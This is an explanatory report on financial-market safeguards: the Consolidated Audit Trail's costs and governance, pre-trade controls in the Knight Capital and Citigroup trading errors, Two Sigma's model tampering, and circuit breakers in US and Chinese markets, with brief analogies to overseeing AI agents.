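In its 2016 plan, the industry expected the CAT to process more than 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it processed 154 trillion events, an average of about 611 billion per trading day. Options are one reason the number is so much higher than expected. Professional options dealers, called market makers, update their quotes constantly as share prices move. The SEC calculated that the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

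The CAT runs on rented cloud computers, and its operators reported what they paid for them. Dividing the fees by the number of events gives the cost per million events:

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

Volume grew by 41% in two years while the unit cost fell by 30%, so the total cost stayed flat. But it was already far above the SEC's 2016 estimate that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, including staff and other expenses. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

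The SEC attributes the overrun largely to trading activity, and a rough calculation supports this. The 2016 figures imply a cost of $3.82 per million records ($55.8 million for 14.6 trillion). Dividing the CAT's first budget for 2025 by the 154 trillion events of 2024 gives $1.61 per million. The CAT therefore cost less per record than the SEC had expected, but there were about ten times as many records. The comparison is approximate because the plan's "records" and the later "events" may not be the same unit.

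Volume is not a complete excuse, however. The exchanges and FINRA cut the 2025 budget twice, to $188 million, and approved about $156 million for 2026. That is 37% less than the first budget for 2025, although nobody expected trading to shrink. Much of the saving came from doing less with each record:

- Since December 2024 the CAT no longer has to link options market makers' quotes into chains. The operators expected this and other changes approved at the same time to save $20 million in the first year, and later raised the figure to $30 million.
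- It can move raw data and working copies to cheaper storage after 15 days.
- In September 2025 the SEC relaxed the rules on reprocessing late records, on the online search tool, and on how long the CAT must store data.

These cuts suggest that the original specification required more than regulators needed, or at least more than they were willing to defend once the bills arrived. The operators say they could not have made the larger savings without the SEC's approval. They drafted further cuts that would have saved $70 million to $90 million a year, but never submitted them because industry representatives objected that some would raise brokers' compliance costs.

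### Who decides and who pays

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT jointly, and a subsidiary of FINRA operates it. The 2025 budget of $188 million included $54 million for the subsidiary's fees and expenses. Each owner has one vote on the committee that governs the system, regardless of how much trading it handles, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

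Brokers pay part of the bill but have no vote. They sit on an advisory committee, which Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, says the owners can and do ignore completely. The SEC could not easily give brokers a vote, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only exchanges and FINRA may vote on committees of this kind. The SEC wrote the requirements that drive much of the cost but did not pay for them from its own budget. No party both set the requirements and paid their full cost, which probably weakened everyone's reasons to economise.

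The method of dividing the bill has also been challenged in court. The SEC approved a formula in September 2023, and on 25 July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in a case brought by the American Securities Association, an industry group. The owners kept the CAT running on reserves they had collected under that formula. Citadel Securities then asked the SEC for new limits on such reserves. The SEC agreed that the petition raised important questions but declined to write a rule immediately.

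A replacement formula followed in March 2026. It divides the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, and it bars exchanges from passing their third on to brokers through a new dedicated fee. The American Securities Association has challenged this version too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

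### Customers' names and the CAT Customer ID

The original plan would have put the names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers of American investors in the same system as their trades. Critics objected that a government database of everyone's investments would allow surveillance without a warrant and attract hackers. Chris Iacovella, the American Securities Association's president, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened the objection about hackers.

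The SEC gradually gave up requiring personal details. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of people in the US. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and arranged for personal details already in the CAT to be deleted. The operators expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year as a result.

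The CAT still gives each customer a code, the CAT Customer ID, which stays the same across brokers. A regulator can therefore see that one customer placed orders through three brokers without knowing who the customer is. To learn the name, the regulator has to ask a broker, either directly or through the old blue-sheet system. This adds a step to each investigation but hardly hinders the search for suspicious patterns, because a pattern of large cancelled orders looks the same with or without a name.

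Removing the code as well would do much more damage. The operators' unsubmitted package included this option, and the SEC has asked for comments on it. Suppose a trader places misleading buy orders through one broker and sells through another. The code links both sets of orders to one customer, revealing a scheme like the spoofing described earlier. Without it, they would look like the orders of two unrelated people. Keeping the code does leave a privacy risk, because a thief who obtained the data would have a detailed record of each coded customer's trading and might be able to identify large investors from it.

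### The case for keeping the CAT

Regulators defend the CAT mainly by arguing that the alternatives lack information they need. The SEC says the CAT is regulators' only source of order-level information across markets, and that investigators use it to look into spoofing and similar schemes. Blue sheets don't include cancelled orders. The clearing houses' daily reports contain totals for each firm or security, which serve only as a starting point. The SEC also collects the exchanges' data feeds in its own system, but even combined, the feeds don't follow an order from the customer onwards.

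FINRA (2026) wrote to the SEC that the CAT has an "essential role" in oversight and benefits both investors and the industry. FINRA knows the system better than almost anyone, but its subsidiary earns fees from running it. FINRA would also lose more than most without the CAT, because it shut down its older order database in September 2021, once the CAT was reliable enough to replace it.

These arguments show that the CAT can do things other records cannot, but not that this is worth $156 million a year. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the CAT or replace it. The agency's later decision to keep collecting substantially the same data is more persuasive than these arguments, because its chair, Paul Atkins, had complained that the CAT's costs "have ballooned beyond belief" and so had little reason to protect it.

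Much of the industry also objects more to how the CAT is managed than to the data it collects. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, blames the system's governance for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". SIFMA wants the SEC to run the CAT and pay for it from the budget Congress grants the agency.

### The SEC's plan to take over

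Atkins set out a plan along these lines in an August 2026 letter, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. The SEC would rescind Rule 613, change the funding, and examine whether it had the resources to oversee the system directly (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

The SEC formally proposed a new rule, 17a-26, on 20 November. It would require exchanges and brokers to report directly to the SEC or to an organisation the SEC appoints. The joint plan and its voting committee would end, and Congress would provide the money. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA supports the proposal, and Randall notes that the American Securities Association does too. FINRA, Citadel and the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe had already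 backed funding through Congress, Legis1 reports. Nasdaq and Cboe also want all exchanges to be guaranteed equal access to the data, which exchanges need to police their own markets.

If Congress funded the CAT through the SEC's budget, investors rather than taxpayers would probably still pay for most or all of it. By law the SEC recovers its annual budget through fees on the exchanges, and in practice the exchanges charge these fees to brokers, who charge them to customers. The main change would be in who controls the spending, since the SEC would have to justify each requirement within its own budget and Congress could refuse to fund it. Congress could also leave the CAT short of money by cutting the SEC's budget for unrelated reasons.

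The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Rule 613 remains in force until the SEC decides, and the SEC has not said when that will be. Under the current funding formula, the CAT may not bill brokers after 31 March 2028, which sets a practical deadline.

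## Knight Capital, Citigroup and checks before an order is sent

Unlike the CAT, a pre-trade control can block an order. It compares each order with limits staff set in advance and rejects any that fall outside them. US brokers have had to use such controls since 2011, and more detailed EU requirements took effect in 2018. Even so, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 each traded more than a billion dollars of shares by mistake. Regulators published detailed accounts of both cases, including which checks worked and which didn't.

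### How a pre-trade control works

A customer's order passes through the broker's software on its way to the exchange. The table shows five common checks, with invented limits for a customer trading a $20 share.

| Check | Example limit | Order it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the market price | A bid of $200, typed instead of $20 |
| Size | $1 million per order | An order for 100,000 shares, worth $2 million |
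| Credit | $5 million in total | A sixth order for $1 million |
| Rate | 100 messages a second | The 101st order, change or cancellation in one second |
| Duplicates | 10 identical orders a minute | The 11th identical order |

The price and size checks need only the order itself and the current market price. The credit check needs a running total that includes orders that haven't traded yet. Suppose a customer with a $5 million limit sends ten orders for $1 million each within the same second. If the software counts only completed trades, all ten pass, and the customer may end up with $10 million of shares.

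None of these checks shows whether the customer meant to place the order. For example, an order for the wrong company's shares passes all five if its price and quantity are normal.

### The Market Access Rule and RTS 6

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code without passing them through the broker's systems. This made trading faster and cheaper and helped customers keep their strategies secret. When nobody checked the orders, traders called the arrangement "naked access". The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them. Some brokers relied on a customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

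The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) justifies the rule with a calculation much like the harm formula. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. That figure is the value of the orders, not the loss, but it also leaves out the time staff would need to decide on a halt and carry it out. At $6 million a second, even a five-second delay would let through $30 million of orders.

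The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies credit and capital thresholds to each customer and to the broker itself. The broker must reject orders that look wrong in price or size, as well as apparent duplicates. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. The broker must review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

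The rule leaves each broker to set its own limits. A single national limit would hardly work, because an order that is routine for a large fund could bankrupt a small one. But a broker can also set a limit so high that it rarely blocks an order.

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It is more specific:

- Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages, and must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it.
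- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable a trading strategy until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Software must raise real-time alerts within five seconds of the event.
- Firms must record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it.
- Firms must have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all markets.

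The kill function lets a firm withdraw its own orders, whereas a trading halt stops everyone on the exchange. To cancel one algorithm's orders, the firm needs good records of which orders came from it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms don't need a single button for all their systems, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order at once.

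Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm that stops a faulty algorithm still owns whatever the algorithm bought and may have to sell it at a loss. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they would manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to test those plans every year.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange launched a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its order router to take part. The router received customers' orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The fault developed over nine years:

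1. The router contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter in the code stopped it from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight reused an old setting to turn on the new program. The same setting had once turned on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete during the update.
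4. In the days before the launch, Knight installed the new software on the router's servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The firm lost over $460 million.

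Knight's checks on incoming orders could not catch this fault, because the 212 orders were genuine and the error arose after they had passed. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would not have required anyone to foresee the Power Peg fault, because any fault that turned one order into thousands would have produced the same mismatch. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

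Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., its system sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned other orders, intended for trading before the opening, but the same missing software update had caused the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either, although they included the name of the code responsible.

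### Forty-five minutes at $10 million a minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. In the online shop described earlier, most of the harm occurred before anyone noticed it, but Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

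At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million. The loss might have been lower still, because one of Knight's attempted repairs made the problem worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a reasonable response to a software fault, but it left all eight servers with the old code while orders carrying the reused setting were still arriving, so those seven began to run Power Peg as well.

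Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to the router. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion, having grown by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a linked limit might have stopped the orders within about a second. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it harder to tell where the new ones came from.

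The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight had concluded that it complied. Its staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks used test data to produce live price quotes. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

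Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, but it had not recognised the risk.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software processed this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, and prepared orders in 349 stocks with a total value of $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated. Most of the details below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

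The trader checked the value of the basket before continuing. But a price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1, and the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the other 646 came from soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. One of these warnings was about the basket's total value, but it did not state the amount because of the missing prices.

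A final confirmation window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell, but the trader clicked "OK". The next table shows what happened to the 349 orders.

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
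| The system suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Before the suspensions and the final cancellation, the system sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. That was less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day. Firms use such algorithms to get better average prices, but this one also slowed the harm. An index of European shares still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute.

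Unlike at Knight, detection took most of the time, about ten minutes, while the decision and the halt together took about three and a half. The orders started trading at 8:56:40. At 9:07 the trader looked at the desk's overall exposure, saw a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one, and found the mistake. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

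Citigroup's monitoring staff had the information much sooner. Their software raised 284 alerts in the first six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, which is roughly the speed RTS 6 requires. Nobody acted on the alerts. The team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it was phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when it got no reply.

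The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### Loose limits and warnings that do not block

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but only 58 of its 349 orders. They missed the rest mainly because they applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion per order, which the FCA considered too high. No hard limit applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The same limit in London would have cancelled all 349 orders.

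A different control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended eight orders. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London, lowered the limit per stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. These changes would stop the same mistake but not all smaller ones. If a trader typed an extra zero and entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be far below $4 billion, and its 349 orders would average only $1.7 million. Unless the basket included rarely traded shares, it might trigger only a soft warning.

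The problem is difficult to avoid because a hard limit has to be higher than the largest order the desk might legitimately place. Separate limits for each trader or type of trade would catch more mistakes but would also block more genuine orders. RTS 6 allows a firm to release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it, so someone other than the trader must look at the order.

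Soft warnings depend on the trader's attention, and a trader who sees 711 of them in one window will be tempted to dismiss them all. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, who approve nearly all of its requests, may have a similar habit. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, a trader who had to retype the value of the basket would probably have entered $58 million, and the software could have compared this with $444 billion. The briefing also recommends alerting monitoring staff when an order triggers several soft blocks, but this would have made little difference at Citigroup, where staff already had hundreds of alerts.

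Staff can also get round a size limit by splitting an order. In May 2018 Citigroup tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, but did not notice that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price. The share price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. ESMA now advises that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order.

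The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems separately and had not followed an order through all of them. A test of the whole path might have revealed that London had no limit on the size of a basket. At Knight, a similar test with the old code still on one server could have shown that the router kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

Regulators have continued to find weaknesses elsewhere. The flash crash that Citigroup's error set off in Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators to review pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money comply with RTS 6. It found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance, according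 to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. This evidence probably makes pre-trade controls look less effective than they are, because a mistake becomes a public case when the controls fail, while an order that a broker blocks in time usually attracts no attention.

### Two Sigma and harm from ordinary orders

Pre-trade controls check for orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced. At Two Sigma, the problem was in the models that decided what to buy and sell. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the developer Jian Wu secretly changed at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly presented them as producing original forecasts when they in effect copied other models' forecasts, and so earned millions of dollars in extra pay. The changes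 caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, and cost some clients at least $165 million. Federal prosecutors have also brought criminal charges against Wu.

The alleged changes lasted 21 months, less than the nearly four years in the CFA Institute's account. In January 2025, the SEC found that Two Sigma employees had identified the underlying vulnerabilities in the models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million on top of the $90 million penalty. It neither admitted nor denied the findings and said it had reported the problem itself, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*.

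The harm averaged about $8 million a month, less than Knight lost in a minute, but it reached $165 million because it continued for 21 months. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that any individual order broke a price or size limit. Tighter limits would therefore have done little, because an order from an altered model could look the same as one from the original.

Controls on the models would have been more likely to work. If Two Sigma had required a second person to approve each change, Wu could not have made the changes alone. Software could also have compared the models' forecasts and flagged any model that suddenly began to copy another. RTS 6 contains a version of the first control, requiring someone designated by senior management to review any material change before it goes live.

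A rule of this kind still depends on what counts as "material". In its 2026 briefing, ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It lists retraining a machine-learning component as one reason to consider retesting an algorithm. The same risk arises when a developer updates an AI agent's underlying model or rewrites its instructions, even if all the agent's later actions stay within its limits.

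## Automatic trading halts in US, Chinese and crypto markets

A circuit breaker stops all trading in a stock or a whole market, whereas pre-trade controls act on one firm's orders. The pause is meant to give people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive. In several cases since 2010, halts worked as designed but still made trading harder, mostly because of how traders, other venues or related securities responded.

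### The parts of a circuit breaker

The designer of a circuit breaker has to choose what to measure, what to compare it with, how large a change triggers a pause, how long the pause lasts and how trading restarts. The table compares three designs.

| | One large US stock | Whole US stock market | Chinese stock market, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Best prices to buy and sell | S&P 500 index | CSI 300 index |
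| Reference value | Average trade price over five minutes | Previous day's close | Previous day's close |
| First threshold | 5% up or down, for 15 seconds | 7% down | 5% up or down |
| Pause | At least five minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Restart | Auction on the stock's main exchange | Auction in each stock | Auction in each stock |

Exchanges call the rule for individual US stocks "limit up–limit down" (LULD). The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the example of a large stock with a reference price of $25.00. The limits, called price bands, are 5% either side, at $23.75 and $26.25, and no venue may trade the stock outside them. Suppose many investors start to sell:

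1. Sellers lower their prices until the best offer is $23.75. The stock enters a "limit state".
2. For 15 seconds, anyone can still buy at $23.75. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, trading continues.
3. If some of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere.
4. The main exchange collects orders and reopens the stock with an auction. If the auction price is $22.00, that becomes the new reference price, with bands at $20.90 and $23.10.

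The 15-second wait prevents many unnecessary pauses. In 2025, US stocks and funds entered a limit state 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 per trading day.

Because the reference price follows the market, LULD limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far. A stock that lost 1% every five minutes would be down more than 11% after an hour without reaching its lower band. The market-wide breaker instead compares the index with the previous day's close, so a slow fall can trigger it too.

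### Uneven slowdowns on 6 May 2010

During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own mechanism for volatile stocks, called "liquidity replenishment points". When a stock's price moved too far too quickly, NYSE slowed trading in that stock and waited for more orders, while other exchanges kept trading it at full speed.

In their preliminary findings, CFTC and SEC staff reported two views on the effect of NYSE's slowdowns. Some people thought they made the falls worse because brokers sent orders to other exchanges instead of waiting. For example, if NYSE had buyers for 5,000 shares at $40.00, another exchange might have buyers for only 200 at $39.90 and 100 at $35.00, followed by stub quotes at one cent. Someone who sold 1,000 shares on that exchange would get one cent each for 700 of them. Others thought the slowdowns helped because they gave new buyers time to come to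 NYSE and absorb some of the selling.

The readings are compatible, since a slowdown could support the price on NYSE and harm sellers elsewhere. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had predicted something similar in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model of two linked markets, only the larger has a circuit breaker. As the price nears the limit that triggers the circuit breaker, traders move to the smaller market, where prices become more volatile.

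However, the slowdowns probably don't directly explain most of the extreme prices. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares. Almost all of these ETFs were listed mainly on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange. A different rule may have mattered more there. It lets an exchange stop sending orders to another that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca in the minutes before 2:40 p.m., which cut their customers off from the main market for most ETFs just before prices collapsed.

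The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan, which took effect in 2013, made venues consistent by applying the same price bands and trading pauses to all of them. But it treats each security separately, even when the price of one depends on another.

### 1,278 pauses on 24 August 2015

LULD had its first large test on 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asian markets. Investors sent US exchanges a very large number of orders to sell at any price, many of which were probably stop-loss orders triggered by falling prices. LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), an NYSE report.

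SEC staff found that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 ETFs and similar products and the other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80% of all ETFs and similar products had no pauses. However, one ETF paused 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which adds up to at least 55 minutes.

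Dealers normally work out what an ETF is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of ten stocks and three of them are not trading. If each of the three might be worth anything from its last price to 20% less, the fund's value is uncertain by 6%. A dealer who usually earns a few hundredths of a percent per trade will then offer much worse prices or stop trading. On 24 August, trading pauses and late openings at NYSE left dealers without some of the prices they needed. NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 a.m.

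Three ETFs that track the S&P 500 can be usefully compared because they hold nearly the same shares. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size for SPY and for Vanguard's fund. The iShares fund paused twice, and between the pauses its gap was more than 250 times the usual size. The comparison shows how badly one fund's market could break down while its close substitutes kept trading. It doesn't show that the first pause caused the breakdown, because a fund that has already lost its buyers is also more likely to reach its lower band. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy found that the pauses occurred both because trading surged and because the firms that usually supply buy and sell orders withdrew.

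Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation. QQQ, a large ETF, holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, and all of them opened on time at 9:30, but it still traded well below the value of its holdings for several minutes.

Dealers gave NYSE several other reasons for withdrawing. Some had reached the risk limits that the Market Access Rule requires and could not buy more until staff overrode those limits. Some trading programs probably treated the extreme prices as data errors and shut down. Dealers also feared that exchanges would cancel trades made at unusual prices. A dealer might buy 100 shares at $96.00 and sell them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange then cancelled only the purchase after the price had risen to $103.00, the dealer would have to buy the shares again and lose $690. Exchanges eventually cancelled very few trades, but nobody knew that at 9:35. These safeguards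 were each reasonable, but together they kept buyers out of a falling market.

### Pauses that slowed the recovery

More than 60% of the pauses happened while prices were rising. In 2015, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a $25.00 stock could fall 10%, to $22.50, before it reached its lower band. From 9:45 the bands were 5%, so the stock could reach two upper bands as it recovered, the first at about $23.63 and, if it reopened at that price, the second at about $24.81. Fifty pauses began at 9:45.

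Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, saw the SEC's emphasis on upward pauses as a sign that it would reconsider treating rises and falls alike. He welcomed this because investors generally worry only about falls. But an investor who buys during a brief, mistaken jump in price also loses money, so removing the upper band would expose buyers to the kind of loss that the lower band prevents for sellers. NYSE more narrowly proposed that stocks that had fallen at the opening keep the wide bands until they recovered.

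The market-wide breaker did not trigger because its measurement was out of date. SPY fell 7.8% below Friday's close, but the S&P 500 index showed a fall of only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. The index provider used each share's latest price on its main exchange, so NYSE companies that had not opened still counted at Friday's price, according to the SEC summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The error may have helped, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40 and a 15-minute halt would have interrupted the recovery. If prices had kept falling, the error would have delayed a halt that the market needed.

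### How to restart trading

Many securities paused again soon after reopening. ICI, the trade association for investment funds, pointed out that LULD specified in detail when to stop trading but did not require exchanges to use the same procedure to restart it. NYSE Arca also limited the price of a reopening auction. If buyers would only pay less than that limit, many sell orders remained after the auction and could soon push the price to the next band. One trader told NYSE that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", meaning one that lasted until enough buyers had arrived.

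Exchanges could also restart trading before they had received the new price bands. This led to 4,059 trades outside the bands on 24 August, usually within milliseconds of an opening or reopening.

The exchanges and the SEC have since corrected several of these faults:

- **Reference price at the opening:** If a stock opened without a trade, LULD used to take the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. For a $20 stock with quotes of $15 and $35, the midpoint was $25, so even a trade at the normal price would have been outside the bands. LULD now uses the previous close. The change in July 2016 cut unnecessary pauses by about 75%, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*.
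- **Missing bands:** Since September 2016, NYSE's exchanges have waited for the new bands before they resume trading.
- **Reopening:** In January 2017 the SEC approved common reopening rules, which Markets Media described as an answer to halts that hid prices and blocked recoveries. Other exchanges must wait for the main exchange to reopen a stock, and the main exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are still far out of balance.
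- **Wide bands at the opening:** The bands now double only in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Exchanges have chosen a different design for overnight trading, which they were due to begin on the evening of 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., a stock may not trade more than 20% below the lower of its closing price and its 7:45 p.m. price, or more than 20% above the higher. If it closed at $25.00 and was at $26.00 at 7:45 p.m., the limits are $20.00 and $31.20. Reaching a limit does not pause trading, so investors can still trade within the limits. The main exchange can choose to halt trading in a stock, but the stock then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session.

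The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) explains that a halted stock will reopen when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers. After a five-minute pause at 2 a.m., there might be hardly anyone at the reopening auction. A circuit breaker for AI agents would similarly need a restart rule based partly on whether someone is available to check the fault.

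### China's four-day breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% move closed the market for the rest of the day.

The index reached both thresholds on the first day. After the 15-minute pause, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in about seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the trading day lasted about half an hour, including the pause. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days, and said that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

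The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a halt and so push the price towards the threshold. Suppose an investor needs to sell shares by the end of the day to repay a loan, and the index is down 5.5%. Without a breaker, the investor could spread the sales over the afternoon to get a better price. But if a further fall of 1.5 percentage points would close the market until the next day, it is safer to sell everything now. If many investors do this, their sales can push the index down far enough to close the market.

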